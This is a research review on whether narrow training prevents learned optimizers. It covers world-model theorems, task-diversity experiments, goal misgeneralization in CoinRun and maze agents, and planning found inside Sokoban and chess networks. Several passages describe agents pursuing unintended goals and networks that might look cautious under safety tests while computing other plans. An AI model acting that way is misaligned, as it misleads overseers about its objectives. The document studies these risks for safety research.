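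The environment has a finite number of states. Each time the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent sees the state in full and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

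Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Theorem 1 states that, when n is greater than 1, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate p̂ whose error satisfies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if p is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.1, at depth 51 and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 501.

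The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens half the time. A researcher gives it a goal it can meet in two ways, each of which starts with pressing a button and then pushing the door 25 times. If the robot presses the green button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses the red button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot presses red when k is small and green when k is large, switching when k is 12 or 13. The researcher can divide that k by 25 to estimate the door's probability of opening as 0.48 or 0.52. The goal has a depth of 51, because each push adds two steps (pushing, then reaching the required result) and the button adds one.

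Richens and colleagues state the theorem for an agent that can handle every goal up to depth n, but the proof needs only a small set of those goals. For the door, the researcher asks the same question with different values of k. To recover the whole environment, the researcher repeats this for each combination of state, action and next state. Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the number of goals required grows in proportion to the numbers of attempts and actions and to the square of the number of states. With 20 states, 5 actions and 25 attempts, that comes to about 50,000 goals, a tiny fraction of all goals of that depth.

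These goals are simple and very similar to one another, but they are long, so the length of tasks matters as well as their variety. Training a robot only on questions about one door could still give it a precise model of that door. Richens and colleagues also infer that some sets of simple tasks teach an agent enough about its environment to generalize, in principle, to any task there, so training an agent on only a few tasks does not guarantee that it will have only a few abilities.

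Theorem 2 covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must reach immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect myopic agent reveal nothing about the value of p. To choose well, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target, but not how likely it is. The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices cannot reveal them.

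A myopic agent therefore does not need a world model, but it could still have one. In next-word prediction, for example, each output is a single step, but training scores the probabilities that the model assigns to words, so the model has to learn to predict. Theorem 2 still supports restricting how far ahead a service has to plan, as well as how many subjects it covers. Hubinger similarly proposed that any learned optimizer in STEM AI should be myopic.

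### How far the knowledge has to extend

An agent with a single objective needs to know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an observer who initially knows nothing about the environment gains exactly n log m bits of information about it by learning which policy is optimal for one reward. Here n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to specify the best action in each state. A full description of the same environment consists of 2,000 probabilities. The result holds for a very broad class of rewards, but only for perfectly optimal policies.

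Real agents, even general ones, are likely to have accurate knowledge of only part of their environment. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that Theorem 1 requires a single limit on the failure rate to hold for every goal. They prove that if goals can be arbitrarily deep, then for any limit below total failure, an imperfect agent will exceed it on some goal, at least when the agent acts deterministically and considers only the goal and the current state.

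Lu and colleagues therefore consider one transition at a time, meaning one action in one state and one possible result. If an agent does well on the goals that test a transition, its choices reveal an accurate estimate of that transition's probability. One part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and another grows with the failure rate. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 5 per cent, the error is at most about 0.025. The agent may be completely wrong about transitions that its goals do not test. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of an environment whose probabilities are already known.

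Richens and colleagues' experiment also suggests that an agent does not have to succeed at every goal for a researcher to recover a world model from its behaviour. They created a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, and estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. Although all the agents failed completely at some goals, the average error in these estimates for goals of depth 50 fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. But they had built the agents with an explicit world model for planning, so the experiment does not show that training would produce such a model in an agent designed without one.

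Nayebi replaces the fixed failure rate with a limit on the agent's average shortfall across a set of bets, and reaches a similar conclusion. The agent must make the predictions that its tasks test, but no theorem of this kind can show that it must make distinctions they never test. This supports part of the reasoning behind AI services. If a service's tasks never depend on how people react, doing them well doesn't require a model of people. The service may still have such a model, especially if its developers adapted it from a language model.

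Limited knowledge can also make search easier. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) tested partial world models, which cover only the states and actions that help with a user's aims. These models give a planner fewer options to consider at each step, and in simulated or physical tabletop robotics tasks they led to higher rewards than full models. In the toy model, narrowing a task lowers the benefit of learned search, but it may also lower f(x), the effort needed to build a good searcher.

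### Agents that see only part of their environment

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which is rarely true outside games and simulations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may act at random. It proves that the choices of such an agent still determine the transition probabilities if its failure rate is below one half. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

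This holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because, as Cifuentes explains, the goals in the proof do not require the agent to find its way around. The agent only has to work out which of the two alternatives is more likely. After that first choice, it can succeed as often as possible by moving at random until it happens to reach the right state. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can reach the right one without being able to tell. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent for which all states looked alike would not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, since random movement would no longer be optimal. The extension is therefore weak evidence about practical services, which have to be quick and usually receive their goals in terms of what they can observe.

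Nayebi's version is closer to practice because its bets are about what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. An agent with a small average shortfall has to bet correctly in most cases where one outcome is clearly more likely, and this requires memory. For example, a robot might face the same closed door twice, once after seeing someone lock it and once after seeing someone unlock it. The door looks the same both times, but the right prediction is different, so a robot whose memory does not distinguish the two cases will get at least one of them wrong. However, a yes-or-no bet shows only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely, so Nayebi needs bets at many different odds to recover the probabilities.

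### From a world model to a search

A learned optimizer needs an objective and a procedure that compares options against it, as well as a world model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose a robot followed a table that listed which button to press for each value of k. It would win its bets, and a researcher could infer the door's probability from its choices, but it would not search. Since the theorem concerns only behaviour, it applies equally to this robot and to one that plans.

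The compression argument closes some of this gap. A table needs a separate entry for each goal, and Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially), so no network could store the whole table. A network that stored the transition probabilities once and calculated each choice from them would be far smaller. One way to calculate a choice is to compare the predicted results of several actions.

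The robot could also win every bet about the door without searching, by following a simple rule of pressing the green button whenever k is at least half the number of pushes. This rule works for any number of pushes. A varied set of long tasks can therefore force an agent to learn a great deal about its environment without determining whether it searches or relies on many such rules. Experiments are needed to find out which of these training produces as tasks become more varied.

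## What experiments on training variety show

Researchers have tested the effect of variety most directly on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They vary the number of training tasks, then check whether the network can do tasks it has never seen. The tests rely on in-context learning, in which a network solves a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Good performance on new tasks suggests that the network has learned a general procedure rather than stored its training tasks. Other experiments, on agents in mazes and video games, test how variety affects the goal an agent learns.

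### From stored tasks to a general procedure

The standard design comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients. The network receives up to 16 examples, each made up of eight numbers and a target. The target is the sum of the eight numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus some random noise. The network predicts each target from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of tasks before training, trained the network only on those, and then tested it on newly drawn ones.

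They compared its predictions with those of two ideal methods. One stores all the training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that best fit the examples so far. No method does better on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the coefficients from the examples and works for any task.

With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer network closely matched the stored-task method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More data from the same tasks brought networks below the threshold closer to the stored-task method and networks above it closer to ridge regression. Networks above the threshold solved new tasks almost as well as possible, but did worse on their training tasks than if they had stored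 them.

The threshold also depends on the network. A smaller, four-layer network switched at about 2,900 tasks, and a stronger penalty on large weights also lowered the threshold. This fits the compression argument, so a developer who uses a small network for a narrow service may lose some of the protection the narrow task was meant to give.

A training set can contain many tasks that are all similar. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much the tasks differed. They used regressions with ten coefficients and treated each task as a point on a sphere. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one point, so that a 15° cap held only very similar tasks and a 180° cap held all of them. Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, they did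 about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the centre of the cap. Adding noise to the targets raised the threshold to about 135°, but changing the number of layers or coefficients had little effect. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94 per cent of the sphere, which makes the result look less impressive, but the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75 per cent.

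Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks, varying the width of the cap and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on few tasks learned only those tasks. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap could also do new tasks inside that cap, and those trained on many tasks from a wide cap could do new tasks anywhere. Training on many tasks from a narrow subject can therefore still produce a procedure that handles unseen cases, but only within that subject.

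This kind of specialisation can also improve performance. When given only a few examples, networks trained on caps of up to about 90° made better predictions inside the cap than ordinary least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about which tasks are likely. With many examples, the network trained on the narrowest cap did worse than least squares. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the error of a simplified transformer on such problems. More training tasks reduce the error if the test tasks are similar, but can increase it if the test tasks are of a kind that is rare in training. The paper also finds that training on the tasks a job involves is not always the best way to prepare a model for that job.

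The shift from stored tasks to a general procedure also occurs outside regression. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found it in three settings. In one, each task is an urn with its own mixture of balls, and the network predicts the next ball from a series of draws. It can do this by working out which training urn the balls came from or by counting the balls of each type. The other settings were linear regression and a classification task in which the network labels an item that appeared earlier in its input. In all three, training on more tasks moved the network towards the general procedure. With an intermediate number of tasks, longer training moved it back towards stored tasks.

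Wurgaft and colleagues explain both movements as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Storing tasks gives better predictions on the training data, but the stored solution grows more complex with each extra task, while the complexity of the general procedure stays the same. Training favours the simpler solution until there has been enough data for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the extra complexity. A formula based on this idea, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

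### How long the general procedure lasts

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. Each task is a different table of these probabilities, known as a Markov chain. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to recognise which chain a sequence came from and recall its probabilities. When trained on more, it learned a procedure that works for any chain. The first layer records which symbol came before each one, and the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came next.

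With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, further training replaced this general procedure with recall. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 7,000 by measuring how long the procedure lasted with fewer chains and estimating the number at which it would last forever. They suggest that a network of this size cannot reliably store and retrieve that many chains.

The lower threshold depends on which mechanism forms faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning of the general mechanism, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorisation easier by giving the network each chain's identity, it rose about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some developed the general mechanism early and others never did. This is an example of the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019.

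Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out how much data each solution needs in an even simpler case. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and each document is a series of words drawn at random from one topic. The general solution estimates a word's probability by adding one to the number of times the word has appeared, then dividing by the number of words so far plus the size of the vocabulary. The specialised solution identifies the topic and uses the probabilities stored for that topic.

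The data needed to learn the counting rule does not depend on the number of topics. But to learn the specialised solution, a network needs more words of training text than there are probabilities to store. For 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, that is about 16,000 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. Doubling the number of topics doubles this amount. With enough topics, the network therefore learns the counting rule first and later replaces it with the specialised solution. One-layer transformers followed the predicted pattern closely, even though Cagnetta and Christensen did not fit the theory to them.

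They conclude that the general solution will inevitably be replaced as the training data grows, unless something limits the network's size or its training. This seems to contradict Raventós and colleagues, who found that above their threshold, more data made networks more general. The limit on size may explain the difference, because a network too small to store tens of thousands of tasks has to keep using the general procedure. In the toy model, by contrast, the training budget does not affect the threshold at which search becomes worthwhile. If these results carry over to larger systems, a developer who wants stored answers would have to train for a long time on few tasks, with a network large enough to store them.

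### Whether the general procedure is an optimizer

These experiments are direct evidence that variety favours general procedures over stored answers, which supports part of the first premise. The thresholds are hard to apply to real services, because a task in the experiments is a list of coefficients or a table of probabilities, and nobody knows how many such tasks answering tax questions involves. If the thresholds for real work were also in the thousands, many useful services would probably exceed them even within a single subject.

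Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning is a form of optimization. Attention layers are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) describes how a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the input, and presents evidence that trained transformers do this. In a regression task, such a network would start with a guess at the coefficients and improve it from layer to layer, without changing its weights.

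*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that training on next-token prediction produces a process of this kind, and uses Hubinger and colleagues' term for it. On this account, the network builds a small model of its input sequence and adjusts that model to reduce the error on the tokens processed so far, although no one designed the network to do this. The process fits the 2019 definition fairly well, since the options are possible models of the sequence and the objective is low error.

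Goddard and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues, who accept that transformers optimize but argue that they must be using second-order methods, which take account of both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. Goddard and colleagues also cite Hill, Eyre and Creager, who found that transformers fail on regression tasks whose coefficients are at right angles to those seen in training. A network that carried out least squares would handle these tasks as easily as any others, so the transformers' procedure may be more closely tied to their training data than the word "optimization" suggests.

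*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* acknowledges that its simplified networks explain only a limited part of a complex process, and that gradient descent may be one of several methods. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers the evidence for learned optimization overwhelming on simple supervised tasks but very limited on more complex ones. It calls for better ways to distinguish learned optimization from other kinds of in-context learning.

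A network's predictions alone cannot show whether it is a learned optimizer. Ridge regression has an exact formula, so a network could reach the same answer by improving a guess step by step or by calculating it directly, and only the first would involve search. Gibson and colleagues traced the mechanism in the Markov chain experiments and found that the general procedure matches symbols and averages what followed them. It does not compare options against an objective, so variety in training can produce a general procedure that is not a learned optimizer.

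Even if the regression networks count as learned optimizers, none of them pursues a goal in an environment. Their predictions don't affect their next inputs, and the error they may be reducing is close to the one their developers trained them to reduce. Evidence of learned planning has to come from networks that choose actions, such as those that play games.

### How narrow data can leave the goal ambiguous

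Narrow training can also make it harder for an agent to learn the right goal. The best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They also tried levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept going all 114 times it reached the wall.

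The game generates its levels automatically, so the training levels varied widely in layout and obstacles, but this variety did not help because the coin's position never changed. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and doing so more often improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that limited variation could be enough to prevent it. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

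The share of varied levels needed depends on the environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested shares from 0.001 to 10 per cent in three kinds of maze. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, and in the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Chests usually outnumbered keys in training but not in the test, so an agent that had learned to value keys would waste time collecting more than it needed. With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished it from the right one, while 1 per cent was enough in the dish maze.

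Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a small share of such levels may fail to correct the goal. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, and that in 99 per cent of training levels, going to the corner is also the best way to reach the cheese. An agent that always goes to the corner then averages at most 0.01 less reward than the best possible agent. If training stops as soon as an agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop with this one. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on the inductive biases of training.

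Restricting training tasks can make these informative cases rarer or remove them. Restriction may therefore make a learned optimizer less likely to appear, but more likely to have the wrong objective if it does. If it halved the first probability and doubled the second, the overall chance of a learned optimizer with the wrong objective would stay the same. None of these experiments measured both effects in the same system, so it is unclear which is larger.

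The balance probably depends on how narrow the training is. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that agents also need varied training to develop skills that work in new situations. Without it, they tend to memorise sequences of actions that fail when something changes. An agent that gets stuck may cause accidents, but it cannot skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Training is more dangerous when it is varied enough to produce robust skills but never varies the feature that identifies the goal, as in CoinRun. A service trained on many thousands of cases from a single hospital might have the same problem.

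Training an agent on a single goal can also give it consistent preferences among things it has never seen. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object and tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. They used each agent's choices on some of the pairs to give every object a score for that agent. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

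Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did, whereas agents in the earlier experiments with a yellow gem and a red line had generally followed colour. Brown and Young also found that after the second stage, agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first, even if the new goal did not share them. Turning an existing agent into a specialist may therefore leave traces of its old goal. Neither these experiments, the earlier maze experiments nor the CoinRun tests show that the agents were learned optimizers.

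Developers may be able to reduce the ambiguity without training on a broad range of subjects, if training includes informative cases, where the goal is separated from the things that usually accompany it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward and train it more on those. In the corner maze, all of these methods produced the right goal when only 1 per cent of levels were informative. The most advanced method succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested when it used the exact best score for each level, but it did worse than standard training in the chest maze when it had to estimate that score. All of these methods also need a reward that is correct in unusual cases, and a way to find or create such cases.

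## Learned planning in networks trained on one game

The second premise of the case for task restriction is that narrow training avoids learned optimizers or makes them harmless. Researchers have tested part of this premise by looking for planning inside networks trained on only one game. The best evidence comes from Sokoban and chess, where networks learned to represent future moves and use them to choose the next one. Restricting a network to one game therefore does not reliably prevent planning. Whether such planning could do harm outside the game is a separate question.

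### Signs of planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the game by reinforcement learning, without giving them a model of the rules or a planning algorithm. Their best network has a memory laid out like the board, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of levels that were not used in training.

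Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the networks' behaviour. They reasoned that a network that plans should do better with more time to compute before acting, so they made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The networks then did about 5 per cent better on levels of medium difficulty, while a simpler type of network did not improve.

Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. A network that trained on 10,000 levels did 6.5 per cent worse on new levels than on its training levels, and a smaller network did 33.5 per cent worse. In the regression experiments, however, the smaller network needed fewer tasks to learn a general procedure, so size does not have a consistent effect. With only 1,000 levels, the networks solved a smaller share even of the levels they had trained on. Guez and colleagues think a large set helps because it lets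 a network progress from easier levels to harder ones. A developer who reduced the variety within the game to discourage planning might therefore end up with a network that plays worse.

A network could play well by using a large collection of heuristics, without planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Together, their predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, and the predictions became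 more accurate when the network had extra time.

To check that the network was using these routes, Bush and colleagues took 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity to represent the long route. In half of the levels the routes were for the player, and in the other half they were for a box. The network took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases when the edit concerned the player's path, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 per cent when it concerned a box. Random edits of similar strength succeeded at most about a third of the time. The routes also became readable at around the same point in training as the network began to benefit from extra time.

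The network also learned to give itself more time to plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. The network's plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made the network wait six steps before moving, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared and the success rate rose by 4.7 per cent. The training reward had no term for thinking time, and the network learned to circle because better plans increased its total reward by more than the extra steps reduced it.

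### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each with a number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, the numbers represent planned movements. For example, a high number in a "box down" channel means that the player will push a box down if it is on that square. A plan to push a box down twice and then right twice appears as two high numbers in a "box down" channel and two in a "box right" channel.

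Short-term path channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and long-term path channels hold later ones. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then transfers it to a short-term channel.

To build a plan, the network first marks squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player. Small sets of weights, called plan extension kernels, then copy each mark to the next square. The trails grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a trail tends to turn only when something blocks it.

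The same kernels remove bad routes. A wall produces a negative number, which the kernels carry back along the trail, erasing it and letting another route develop. In one level, a trail from the target passed a junction and ran into a wall. The negative numbers spread back towards the junction, and the trail then took the other branch and met the trail from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the numbers near the wall to be positive, the network tried to plan a path through it. They repeated this edit in similar situations across 512 levels, and it prevented the erasure 85.1 per cent of the time in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones.

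If a box has two possible routes, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a route that is slightly more active soon eliminates the other. Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

They then tested how much the network depends on its path channels. At each step, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recalculate those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

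They also edited the channels on 10,000 moves to make the player take a different action. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time for the box channels and 53.2 per cent for the channels for the player's own movement, partly because the latter matter only when the player is not pushing a box. Similar edits based on probes had worked 82.5 and 20.7 per cent of the time. The channels therefore reflect what the network uses more accurately than the probes do, particularly for the player's own path.

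Taufeeque and colleagues found the mechanism's path channels and extension kernels in four more networks that differed only in random seed, and suppression between directions in most of them. In the main network, the suppression appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, so stopping training early enough to avoid it would be impractical. All five networks had the same design, which suits a puzzle on a grid because each part of the memory corresponds to a square. Other designs may learn a different method, although Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a more standard type of image network.

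### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. The network suggests promising moves, and the search explores where they lead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network still plays very well, with a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess, even though it chooses each move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

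The experiment used about 22,500 puzzles, selected because the network solves them but a weaker version does not. In each one, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player makes a follow-up move. If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on information about the follow-up.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, with a piece added, moved or removed so that the network preferred a different move. They then copied the internal activity for one square from the altered puzzle into the original. If this substitution makes the network much less likely to choose the correct move, the original activity on that square must have carried information the network needed.

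Patching the square where the follow-up move would land, in a middle layer, had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, even the most important of the other squares had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting that connection had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability from 50 to 18 per cent.

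A probe could also predict the follow-up move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when the network's weights were random. These results come from difficult puzzles that the network solves, so they do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether it compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer sequences of moves and found that the network's activity contained information about the fifth move and, much more faintly, the seventh, counting both players' moves. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disrupting the network's activity for the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if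 it were comparing the two.

Cruz also found that the mechanism varies with the position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when a checkmate is near, while another head has a similar function in other positions. A general search procedure might contain specialised parts like these, but so might a large set of learned patterns. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

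### Correct solutions that the network discards

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final layer chose another. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The look-ahead still seemed to work, and a probe could predict the follow-up move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

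The correct move in a forgotten puzzle usually begins a line that sacrifices material, but the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to "safety priors", habits of cautious chess that would be sensible in most positions but wrong in these. The change away from the correct move happens mainly in the last part of the final layer.

To test this explanation, they calculated a change to the network's activity that would make it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and applied it just before the final layers. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. However, the altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement may therefore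 come from a general shift towards aggressive moves, which puzzles tend to reward, rather than from recovering solutions the network had already found.

Leela's training affects what we can conclude from these results about learned search. Its developers train the network to predict how often an explicit search visits each possible move, and the version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from records of an earlier model's searches. The network may therefore have copied search rather than invented it. The training target contained only the number of visits to each move, not the steps of the search, so the network had to find its own way of reproducing the results. Still, looking ahead may well be the best way to predict the results of a search.

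The Sokoban network learned only from rewards, so it is better evidence than Leela that ordinary training on one game can produce planning. Leela is closer to a specialist trained on the outputs of a more capable system, which is a common way to make small models cheaply. This training may favour learning search even if the specialist's own task would not.

Leela's mistakes also do not come from a badly chosen training target. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits. Training on these positions would have taught the network to play the right move, but they probably never came up in training.

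### Whether these networks are learned optimizers

Under the 2019 definition, a learned optimizer must search among options using an objective explicitly represented inside it. The Sokoban network clearly has options, since its channels can hold competing routes, and it predicts where each push will take a box. It is less clear whether the network scores the routes against an objective.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not search in this sense. They could not find a value for each plan in the network's activity. The thinking time a level needed also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined on it. In 2025, after working out the mechanism, they took the opposite view. They argue that the numbers in the path channels act as values, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network takes the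 route with the higher numbers. They conclude that learned optimizers that act in an environment exist, and present the network as an example.

If Taufeeque and colleagues are right, the network's learned objective differs slightly from its training objective. Training penalised every step, so a short route should score higher than a long one. But they found no sign that the values in the path channels depend on a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because it connects first. They showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. In ordinary levels, the difference is harmless and would be hard to notice from behaviour.

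This also shows how hard it is to separate an objective from the planning process around it. The network tends to take short routes because of the speed at which trails grow, and no part of it seems to store a rule that shorter is better. The goal of getting boxes onto targets is easier to locate, because particular weights respond to targets and start trails there. A stronger test would change only those weights and check whether the rest of the network then planned for a different goal. The experiments so far have changed the network's plans, or how far it can extend them, but not its goal.

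Leela's network fits the definition less well. It has an explicit standard, since one of its outputs estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move the network plays, so an optimizer that applied the standard just one move ahead would choose correctly. Sandmann and colleagues selected these puzzles because the network fails them, so they do not represent its play in general. They do show that its final choice can depend on heuristics that conflict with its own look-ahead and evaluation.

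Both networks therefore combine something like planning with learned habits, and only the Sokoban network can reasonably be called a learned optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot explain how it switches between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes its plan. This mixture makes a network less predictable than a pure optimizer. A safety test might find only cautious behaviour while the network was still computing more aggressive plans, and a small change to its activity could make it act on them.

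### What the search is about

Sokoban and chess are narrow subjects with many possible positions, so training unsurprisingly favoured planning. Restricting the number of situations as well might not prevent planning, if even a single long maze can be enough to produce search. The claim that narrow training avoids learned optimizers therefore looks weak for most useful jobs. But the second premise would still hold if narrow training made learned optimizers harmless.

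Hubinger and colleagues worry most about learned optimizers whose objectives and methods carry over to the real world. The Sokoban networks' methods do carry over to harder puzzles. Guez and colleagues' network trained on levels with four boxes and did only 3.5 per cent worse with seven. Taufeeque and colleagues' network trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a level on a 40-by-40 grid after they strengthened some of its weights. But these are still Sokoban puzzles, and the extension kernels' predictions of which square a box will reach after a push are of no use in dealing with people, money or the computer that runs the game.

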